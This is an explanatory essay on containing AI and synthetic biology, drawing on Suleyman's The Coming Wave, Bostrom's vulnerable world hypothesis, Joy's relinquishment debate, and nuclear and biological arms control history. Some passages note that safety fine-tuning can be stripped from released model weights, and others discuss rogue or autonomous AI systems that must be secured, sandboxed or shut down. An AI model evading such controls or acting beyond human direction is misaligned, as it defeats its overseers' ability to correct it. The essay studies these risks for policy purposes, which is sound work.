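# Containment of powerful technologies: what it would require and why it might fail

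## What does it mean to contain a technology?

Containment is the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage, from the first prototype to worldwide use. Mustafa Suleyman gave the word this meaning in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. He is mainly concerned with artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), and he argues that societies must contain both but may be unable to. Suleyman is the best-known advocate of containing AI, and he also develops it. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI.

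The glossary of *The Coming Wave* defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The fuller definition, in a chapter the publisher has reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place, but only "in some circumstances". A few months after the book came out, Suleyman wrote in *Containment for AI* (2024) that societies have to contain both AI's spread and the damage it does, and have to remain "capable, at the limit, of saying no".

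Containment therefore has three parts: keeping a technology from spreading, limiting the harm it does once it has spread, and keeping the power to refuse it or shut it down. Suleyman does not number them, but numbering them is useful because in practice one is often achieved without the others.

### Spread, harm and the power to refuse

Suleyman and Bhaskar list planes among the technologies that became cheaper and easier to use until they were everywhere. Yet in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman cited aircraft as a containment success, calling them "unbelievably safe" and crediting "an extremely strict licensing regime". Aircraft can be both widespread and contained because regulators decide which designs may fly and who may fly them, and can ground a fleet when something goes wrong.

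Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once standard in refrigerators, show a different mix of failed and successful containment. Their makers did not know the gases would damage the ozone layer, and by the time governments acted, the gases were in kitchens all over the world and the damage was well under way. Governments could still shut the technology down, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes were available, as Suleyman (2023) points out in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*.

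Few states have nuclear weapons, and only the United States has used them in war, twice in 1945. But states still deploy thousands of warheads, and Suleyman cites a long record of accidents and close calls and concludes that the bomb is "a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread. No one outside the nuclear states can shut down their arsenals, which have shrunk since the 1980s because those states chose to reduce them. A claim that governments contained a technology, or failed to, therefore means little unless it specifies whether they limited its spread, its use or the amount that exists, prevented accidents, or kept the ability to shut it down.

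### How developers make and release AI models

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them. The developer sets the weights through training, which means feeding the model text, images or other data, measuring how far its output is from the output wanted, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Compute, the processing power for this work, comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. According to Suleyman in early 2024, leading models had grown from millions of parameters to trillions in just a few years, and the computation used to train large models had grown a billionfold in a decade. Few organisations can afford that much compute, so few can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time.

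A trained model's weights stay fixed when it runs, and answering one request takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Finding the weights is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing.

A developer's ability to contain a model depends heavily on how it releases the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can log requests, refuse some, cut off an account or withdraw the model. In an open release, it publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, interviewing Suleyman in 2023, said that developers lose control over what happens to the weights once they release them. He also thought it trivial to remove the effects of fine-tuning, the later round of training that teaches a model, among other things,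 to refuse criminal requests. Suleyman thought this took real expertise, but he did not dispute the point about control.

Suleyman thought that Llama 2, an open-weight model Meta had just released, added no material risk of catastrophe, and he was glad it was available. He objected to automatically releasing every later generation in the same way. He also admitted to "a total conflict of interest", since he was then running a richly funded company.

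Once a model's weights are published, the model has spread and nobody can recall it. Containment can then only limit the harm. Defenders can repair the systems that the model might help someone attack, police can pursue people who misuse it, and whoever runs it still needs chips. Suleyman relied on these remaining controls, and expected a lot of the police, when he told Axios that people could stay in control even of a fully open model, because AI depends on chips and cables and "the internet is quite a well-policed environment".

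### How people order DNA

Synthetic biology is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. It works on DNA, the long molecule whose four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, carry the instructions that a cell follows. Reading those units is called sequencing, and writing new DNA is called synthesis. In an interview in *AI and society* (Heuer, 2024), Suleyman says the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen from more than a billion dollars to a couple of hundred in twenty years. He thinks synthesis makes the field as general in its uses as AI.

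A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA usually buys it. The researcher sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the strand and ships it, and the researcher can join short pieces into longer ones. Because the supplier sees both the sequence and the customer before shipping, it can check them for signs of danger, a practice known as DNA synthesis screening. A laboratory with its own synthesizer doesn't need to order from a supplier. Such a machine fits on a bench and, according to Suleyman and Bhaskar, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

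Suleyman's book describes a seminar on technology risks, held shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, where an unnamed professor said that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others objected that such diseases must surely be difficult to create. An anecdote cannot settle who was right, and turning a strand of DNA into a working virus takes laboratory skill, but the exchange explains why a book mostly about AI has a chapter on biology. It also points to a difference between the two fields, because although a dangerous genetic sequence is as easy to copy as an AI model's weights, someone still has to grow the pathogen.

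Suleyman judges how easily a technology can be contained by asking whether it has one use, like a nuclear weapon, or many, like a computer; whether it is a physical object or mostly information; how fast its price is falling; whether it favours attack or defence; and whether its makers depend on scarce materials or skills. AI and synthetic biology are hard to contain by most of these criteria. Scarcity is the exception, because advanced chips need specialised machines and knowledge that few possess, and only a small pool of people worldwide could staff a synthetic biology company. He thinks both constraints help containment "in the near term". A choke point is a stage of production with so few suppliers that restricting them restricts everyone downstream.

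### Neighbouring ideas

The word "containment" has Cold War associations. Early in that conflict, the American diplomat George F. Kennan argued for using military strength, along with economic and cultural pressure, to keep the Soviet Union behind its borders. Suleyman borrows the breadth of Kennan's approach, with laws, treaties and public opinion working toward the same goal over decades, but not its focus on an adversary. He wants a balance between people and their tools, and says that containing AI is not a competition with some new Soviet Union.

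In practice the two are harder to separate. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are an obvious way to slow the spread of AI, and Suleyman described them to 80,000 Hours as "a declaration of economic war". In a passage from the book quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, he concedes that measures against proliferation will sometimes look, perhaps rightly, like "unbridled U.S. hegemony".

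Computer scientists use "containment" more narrowly, to mean running a program or an AI system in a sealed environment from which it cannot reach other machines. Suleyman thinks a "magic box" of that sort may be right for rogue malware or an engineered pathogen, but he prefers to speak of guardrails for everything else. The two senses differ in scale, since even a perfect box in one laboratory does not constrain work in any other.

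Containment also differs from a moratorium, which is a decision to stop. Containment includes the standing ability to enforce such a decision, whether or not anyone makes it, much as an aviation authority can ground aircraft even when it has no wish to. A workshop paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), sets out what governments would need in place to carry out a coordinated halt. Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that moratoriums will happen, because neither states nor companies will give up something so valuable on their own. They also think bans are themselves dangerous, because societies that stop innovating tend to collapse. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* accordingly presents Suleyman's choice as one between halting progress, letting it run and containing it. That division may be too neat, since someone who could never halt anything would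 not have containment either. The terms were still loose in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies were discussing a joint slowdown. Herrera (2026) wrote in *Microsoft AI chief* that it was unclear whether a pause would mean stopping certain work outright or only slowing it, and how anyone would monitor the companies that signed up.

Nonproliferation, the attempt to keep most actors from getting a dangerous capability, is one part of containment. It can succeed while the rest fails, because it does not control how the few who have the capability behave.

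Alignment concerns the system's own conduct. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes it as making an AI "care" enough about people not to harm them. An aligned model might well refuse to help a poisoner, but somebody who holds its weights may be able to retrain it, and a rival developer may never have aligned its own model. Containment has to deal with both models that are dangerous in themselves and people who use models to do harm, a distinction Suleyman insisted on when speaking to 80,000 Hours.

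The same November 2025 essay uses "contain" more narrowly than the book does. In the essay, containing a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human performance, means to "secure and control" it, a task Suleyman lists alongside aligning it. Microsoft has mostly kept to this usage. *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes containment and alignment as "red lines" that a superintelligent tool must satisfy before release. Herrera reports that the code of conduct Microsoft published in September 2026 centres on control of the model and a clear chain of command. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), from December in The News International, gives Suleyman's rule that "if we can't align it we should not build it".

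These commitments cover what one developer will build, so Microsoft could honour all of them while other firms trained, published or lost control of equally capable models. Suleyman acknowledges this in the essay, writing that every laboratory, start-up and government would also have to contain and align such systems "constantly, in perpetuity", before anyone dealt with bad actors. Still, the emphasis has moved from society's control of a technology to a company's control of its product. From here on, "containment" has its wider 2023 meaning, and "securing and controlling a system" refers to the narrower task.

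### The ten steps

Suleyman sees containment as many measures used together. Regulation is essential, he writes, but it does not stop accidents or determined criminals, and it does not change the financial and military reasons for racing ahead. The book therefore ends with ten steps, starting with code and DNA and working outward to treaties and public movements. The table numbers the steps in his order, but the three groups are not his.

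| Group | Step | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1. Technical safety | An "Apollo program" of engineering work on AI safety and biosafety |
| Technical | 2. Audits | Checks that safety measures work as intended |
| Technical | 3. Choke points | Slowing development to buy time for regulators and defences |
| Institutional | 5. Businesses | Companies whose incentives join profit to a wider purpose |
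| Institutional | 6. Government | States that build technology themselves, set standards and regulate |
| Institutional | 7. Alliances | Treaties and shared rules across borders |
| Social | 4. Makers | Critics who help build the technology, with controls in it from the start |
| Social | 8. Culture | Developers who share their failures openly and quickly |
| Social | 9. Movements | Public pressure on everyone else in the table |
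| All three | 10. Coherence | Making the other nine reinforce one another |

Only three of these ten steps directly affect spread: choke points, treaties, and government licences for the most sophisticated AI, a measure highlighted in Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* (2023). A country could carry out the other seven in full without changing proliferation much. The power to refuse depends partly on those licences and partly on a "bulletproof off switch", an engineering measure from the first step.

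Lists of the ten steps differ on the last one. A sidebar to Heuer's interview gives it as not relying too much on delay. *AI's Wave* (2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the text itself, where the tenth step is "coherence". This is an odd step because it is less a measure than a condition on the other nine.

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals naive, especially the comparison to Apollo. They borrow the economist Richard R. Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone could tell when the astronauts had arrived. An international programme for AI safety has no such clear endpoint, and the parties to it would not agree on a goal.

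Suleyman's definition also treats containment as an ability without specifying whose. A regulator, a company and an alliance of states might each have some of it, and one might gain it at another's expense. Suleyman is aware of this gap. Technologists like to say that because "we" build technology, "we" can fix the problems it causes. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, he objects that "there is no functional 'we' here", and his ninth step is to build one.

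## Why is containment called both necessary and impossible?

Suleyman and Bhaskar titled the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible", and they mean both. Many of their reasons for thinking societies need containment are also reasons they expect it to fail, because a cheap tool that does almost anything is dangerous in the wrong hands and hard to keep out of them. The book does not list the premises behind either claim, but listing them makes both claims easier to test.

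### The argument for necessity

1. The means of causing mass death or destruction are getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people can get them.
2. Among enough people, some would use them.
3. One success could be a catastrophe, and nobody can count on a defence being ready in time.
4. Therefore, unless societies limit who gets these means, what people do with them or how much damage follows, a catastrophe is likely sooner or later.

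Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, who reviewed Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for Joint Force Quarterly in 2025, accept its premise that falling costs drive innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do. They also take from the book that almost anyone could eventually use American or Chinese advances.

Suleyman and Bhaskar say four features of AI and synthetic biology make containment hard: asymmetry, "hyper-evolution", "omni-use" and autonomy. *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, a reader's notes on their book, explains each one. Asymmetry means a few people can do enormous harm, and defending against them costs far more than attacking. One engineered pathogen could start a pandemic. Hyper-evolution is improvement so fast that laws and institutions cannot keep up. Omni-use means one technology serves many purposes, so an AI system that searches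 for medicines can also search for poisons. Autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step.

The argument that containment is necessary rests mainly on asymmetry, while fast improvement and many uses mainly explain why control is difficult. Autonomy adds a danger that the four premises leave out, since a system acting on its own could do harm that nobody intended. People use even simple inventions in ways their makers did not intend. Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers only wanted music.

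### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument for necessity more carefully in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is luck rather than good policy.

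Bostrom's main example begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. No government could have removed metal from the economy, and any inventive physics student could soon have worked out the method. Szilard could hardly have kept it secret either, because to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further.

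The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
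- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who would cause the damage and why.

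| Type | Who could cause the devastation | Why they would do it | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Any of a great many individuals or small groups | A few want destruction, and the means are easy to get | A nuclear bomb that anyone can build from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states | Each gains by striking, or fears that a rival will strike first | A Cold War in which one surprise attack could wipe out the other side's arsenal |
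| 2b, "worse global warming" | A huge number of people, none of whom does much harm alone | Each gains a little from a slightly damaging act | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Whoever first uses the technology | They believe the benefits outweigh the risks, and are wrong | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

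Suleyman's warning about home-made pathogens concerns the "easy nukes" type, as does most of the case for nonproliferation. Limiting a capability to a few actors would do little about a "safe first strike", because the dangerous actors in that case are the governments that would enforce the limits.

The builders of the first atomic bomb worried about something like the "surprising strangelets" type. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert added to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

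The more damage a single use of a technology can do, the harder the technology can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build a weapon with a year's work. If the weapon were a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. This is a reason to take biological threats seriously even if making a dangerous virus stays fairly hard.

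Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also thinks a vulnerable world could in principle protect itself, in the general case through far more surveillance and global governance than exist today.

### How small chances add up

The premise that some people would use such destructive power may sound like a dark view of human nature, but it requires only a very small chance per person. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups are capable of an attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of carrying one out in a given year. The chance that a particular one refrains is 0.999. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 37%, so the chance of at least one attack is

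1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This result assumes that the actors are independent, meaning that what one does doesn't change the odds that another attacks. But real actors read the same news, face the same police and copy each other. In the extreme case, if all 1,000 acted together or not at all, the yearly chance of any attack would be only 0.1%, but all of them would attack at once.

Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the figure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every actor's yearly probability is 0.2% and a 50% chance that it is zero for all of them. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one attack drops to about 43%.

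Bostrom expects more people to be tempted to commit an act of mass destruction once somebody has made it famous. Copycats who would never have acted first make further attacks more likely, but they don't change the 63% chance of a first attack.

The 63% also covers attacks of any kind, most of which might fail or do limited damage. If one attack in a hundred caused a catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 1%.

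Reducing the number of capable actors helps, but it takes a large reduction to make an attack unlikely. With 500 actors, the yearly chance of an attack is 39%, and it falls to 1% only when about ten are left. Bostrom is even less hopeful about reducing the number of people who want mass destruction. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and over most of that range, half as many willing people would still be enough for mass destruction.

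### The argument for impossibility

1. Foundational technologies have always become cheaper, easier to use and widespread.
2. Strong incentives push many separate people, firms and states to develop AI and synthetic biology.
3. General technologies are hard to restrict, because their dangerous and valuable uses depend on the same tools.
4. Control would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely.
5. Therefore control will fail.

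Suleyman calls the spread of technology a "seemingly immutable law". His examples include pottery and photography, which few governments ever tried to stop. Past spread is therefore good evidence of what happens when nobody resists, but weaker evidence of what a determined effort could achieve.

The premise about incentives is stronger, because the incentives have different sources and removing one would leave the rest. In his interview with Heuer, Suleyman named competition between states, huge financial rewards and an open research culture, and suggested that stopping them all would be hard.

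Competition can push careful people into taking risks they would rather avoid. Bostrom imagines that the builders of the atomic bomb had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would surely have wanted humanity to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. The reviewers Khooshabeh and Underwood object that this kind of rivalry isn't inevitable. States could choose détente and give up some sovereignty in order to cooperate, and the reviewers think states would have to, because no single country could contain these technologies alone. Their objection is fair, though a state would need some assurance that its rivals had made the same choice.

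Profit matters more now than it did for nuclear weapons, which governments developed in their own laboratories. Companies build AI and biotechnology to sell. Open research also spreads results widely, and scientists' careers depend on publishing.

Real needs are another, legitimate incentive. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and biotechnology to help with disease, clean energy, food and ageing populations. They also think stagnation is dangerous, so they describe a "dilemma" in which either having these technologies or doing without them could eventually end in disaster.

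Ego is another obstacle to containment. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the appeal of nuclear weapons to the people who design them. Dyson, who had felt it himself, spoke of "an illusion of illimitable power" and of technical arrogance. Joy thinks momentum was the main reason work on the bomb continued after Germany's surrender had removed its original purpose.

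All these incentives are harder to resist when a technology has many uses. Banning a tool that hospitals, farms and software companies rely on would cause much wider losses than banning a product that has one harmful use. Joy saw that inspectors would also find it harder to check that someone has given up an activity the more it resembles legitimate work.

The premise that control must hold indefinitely is also a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system of controls has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that this chance stays the same however long the system has lasted. It survives 50 years with probability

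0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%,

and a century with probability 37%. Any fixed yearly chance of failure, however small, makes failure practically certain in the end.

This calculation assumes that the years are independent and equally risky, which may not be true. Inspectors could learn from near misses and close the gaps they find. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the system would have about an 86% chance of never failing. Risk could also rise as equipment gets cheaper and officials grow complacent, and then 61% would be too optimistic. The calculation also treats the first failure as the end, but a real failure might be a leak that the authorities can stop.

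Control may not have to last forever. Bostrom describes a period of vulnerability that begins when someone discovers a destructive technology and ends when people can afford protection that keeps the damage tolerable. Controls have to hold only until then. For some technologies, such protection may never exist, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could be one of them.

### Do the conclusions follow?

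If the arguments that containment is necessary and that it is impossible were both sound, civilization would need something it could not have, just as a lifeboat crew may need more fresh water than it has on board. Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, read Suleyman as arguing that containment is the "necessary precondition" for managing AI, but this would not show that containment is possible.

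In Biopolitical Times' *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a reviewer for a genetics watchdog accuses the book of this mistake, saying it dismisses the difficulty of global regulation as though problems "have to be overcome and therefore they will be". The criticism is fair if Suleyman means "containment must be possible" as an inference. The phrase can also be read as a statement of resolve, which fits what he says elsewhere. He admits that nobody has a plan, and he told Heuer that containment looks almost impossible but that people should keep going. That is reasonable if the attempt has some chance of success and doesn't make matters worse.

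Containment can be worth attempting even if nobody has ever contained a technology perfectly. In the example above, cutting the yearly risk of failure from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of getting through 50 years from 61% to 78%. Whether that gain justifies the controls depends on their downsides.

The two arguments also partly differ in scope, since the argument for necessity concerns a few capabilities, such as making a pathogen that could kill millions, while the argument for impossibility concerns AI and synthetic biology as a whole. Both conclusions can be true if the general technology spreads while the worst capabilities stay rare.

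Bostrom makes much the same distinction. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours limited restraint. His example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make bomb material easier to produce. He argues that even if every possible technology arrives eventually, defences should come before the weapons they protect against. This approach is hard to apply to AI, because the same model may have both useful and dangerous abilities.

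### Is the threat overstated?

Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, who reviewed Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for Air University Press, thinks it overstates the danger. He finds its scenarios of surveillance states and all-powerful corporations plausible, but criticizes it for concentrating on worst cases and neglecting the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. He also considers most of the book's ten steps unattainable because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need.

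Biopolitical Times doubts that the technology works as well as the book assumes. This objection has weakened considerably for AI since the book came out. In biology, the reviewer points to human embryos, where gene editing has caused large unintended deletions and rearrangements of DNA. That is a serious obstacle to editing embryos safely, but it is weaker evidence about weapons, because someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need to meet medical standards.

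Suleyman first replies that people tend to look away from dark possibilities, a habit he calls "pessimism aversion" and says he was prone to for too long. He once gave a dozen technology leaders a talk about AI's dangers, ending with a picture of the townspeople from *The Simpsons* carrying clubs and torches, and met blank stares. Pessimism aversion may explain why some people dismiss a warning, but it doesn't make the warning right. Someone who had examined the evidence and found it weak would look much the same to him.

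His better reply is that even an unlikely disaster may deserve urgent attention, because the possible losses are so large. But this leaves open how much to spend, since almost any restriction looks worthwhile if the imagined loss is large enough. An advocate of a particular measure still has to estimate how likely the disaster is and how much the measure would reduce the risk.

Bostrom doubts that we can rely on gradual adaptation. People adapt well when they can see a problem coming and have time to act. Yet even during the Cold War, when it was widely accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new technology might allow much less time. In his worst case, a researcher publishes a result and a blogger explains how to turn it into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond. He and Worley therefore disagree largely about how much warning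 people would get.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

The same dispute took place a generation earlier. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his essay in Wired in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge and that their products could copy themselves. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

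He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would not be ready in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were supposed to stop. That left relinquishment, which goes further than what Suleyman proposes. People would have to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The philosopher Max More attacked relinquishment more fiercely in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to it, and that if only the responsible ones gave up a technology, the hateful and the power-hungry would have it to themselves. He also thought relinquishment was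 wrong, because billions of people would go on suffering from illnesses the technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because belief demands little and disbelief risks eternal damnation. He said Joy had made relinquishment look like a good bet by ignoring how much people would lose and how unlikely it was to succeed.

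More's objection that a ban disarms the responsible is strong when only some countries observe the ban. But he accepted that cautious developers could avoid particular dangers, for example by designing tiny machines that stop working without some rare ingredient. He also treated the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that control fails, but Bostrom notes that only nine states have them and gives treaties part of the credit.

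The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that nobody could choose what to give up. In excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He argues that if people cannot answer that about an old invention, they can hardly judge a future one. This is a strong objection to restricting whole fields of research, but it matters less for a pathogen with no peaceful use, since people can decide against making it without weighing its overall effect on society.

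Two other critics, Brown and Duguid, thought that Joy had left society out. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recall that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and neither happened. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) blame tunnel vision for making a technology-driven future seem unavoidable. Joy's own forecasts were unreliable too. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come. Still, a failed forecast about one technology does not make the others safe, and the institutions that Brown and Duguid have in mind may include the controls that Joy was asking for.

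Joy expected resistance, especially over privacy and trade secrets, because inspectors would have to look inside commercial laboratories and computer networks. But he did not think relinquishment was hopeless. His main precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he explained it, these weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily.

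## Has any powerful technology been contained before?

Joy found one precedent encouraging, but Suleyman thinks most of history is evidence against containment. He and Bhaskar see a "pronounced pattern of proliferation" in the past, and Suleyman gives two examples. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars by 1893, and the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines.

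These inventions, too, met little resistance, so a better test is what happened when somebody with power tried to stop a technology.

### The failures on Suleyman's list

The book, as P2P Foundation paraphrases it, lists attempts to contain technology that failed in the long run. They include attempts to restrict the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving), and efforts by Japan's Tokugawa shoguns and China's Qianlong emperor to keep out foreign technology.

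In the printing example, as Worley's review for Air University relates it, the Ottoman Empire tried and failed to restrict the press. Historians doubt the usual story that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to early modern European writers, from whom nineteenth-century Ottomans and then twentieth-century historians adopted it. No text of the decrees survives, according to a summary of Schwartz's article that Pearse later added to *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009). İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the bans unfounded and points out that merchants brought Arabic books printed in Europe into the empire from very early on.

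In 1727 the sultan licensed a press for Ottoman Turkish books, but Istanbul printed only about 13,000 copies in the rest of the century. Weak demand explains this low output better than a ban does. The Ottoman press is therefore a poor example of failed containment, since it is doubtful anyone was trying to contain it.

The Japanese did not give up guns after 1637, although writers on Japan have repeated that myth. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in 1979 that they did, and that they returned to the sword for more than two centuries. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected this since the 1980s. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. Villagers on Shiiba mountain owned 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

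The shoguns did control guns, however. They concentrated gun-making in a few towns, required approval for gun sales, and had officials license village guns for hunting and for scaring boar and deer away from crops. Production fell steeply after the 1660s. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth, who believes the government ended gun manufacturing on purpose, although peace had also removed most of the need for new weapons. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, writes that the gun became "domesticated". The shoguns failed at nonproliferation, since guns remained common, but they limited harm fairly well, since villagers seldom turned guns on their rulers.

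Suleyman is criticizing Japan's wider policy of isolation. According to The Japan Times (2023), the decisive decree came in 1637 and the policy lasted until 1854, when American warships forced Japan to open. He is right that it eventually failed, but it held for 217 years. Its weakness was that the shoguns could restrict only Japan, while other countries kept improving their ships and guns.

### Nuclear weapons

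In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that the world, which then had four nuclear powers, might have ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later it has nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The first plan to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations, but the Soviet Union would not accept the strict monitoring and sanctions it required (Trager 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). Governments later agreed to a weaker arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, five states kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire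 any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

Inspectors can check that promise because states need large plants to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, keeps accounts of this material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a state to make one bomb, and it tries to notice if that much goes missing. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large enrichment programme at sites it had never declared. The agency has since asked states for broader rights to visit undeclared places, but not all have agreed.

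The controls had other gaps too. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, which was easier than smuggling nuclear material in quantity, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Critics whom Trager cites also blame the treaty's central bargain, arguing that help with civilian reactors led some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

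Treaties and inspections are only part of the reason few states have nuclear weapons. Many states felt safe under American or Soviet protection, and the weapons are expensive. Governments have also used force, most visibly in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites.

Most governments that explored building nuclear weapons did not build them. Counts of past nuclear weapons programmes, including some that states only considered, range from 31 to 38. Ten states have built a bomb, including South Africa, which made six and then dismantled them. That leaves 21 to 28 programmes that produced no weapon, or about 70% of the total.

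The number of nuclear states doesn't measure how well accidents are prevented. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own judgement that the alarm was false. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Suleyman adds a smaller example from 2017, when nuclear material disappeared from an American government employee's car. Such incidents are a fair reason for his refusal to call the bomb truly contained.

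### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972, and nearly all states have now joined. But the convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

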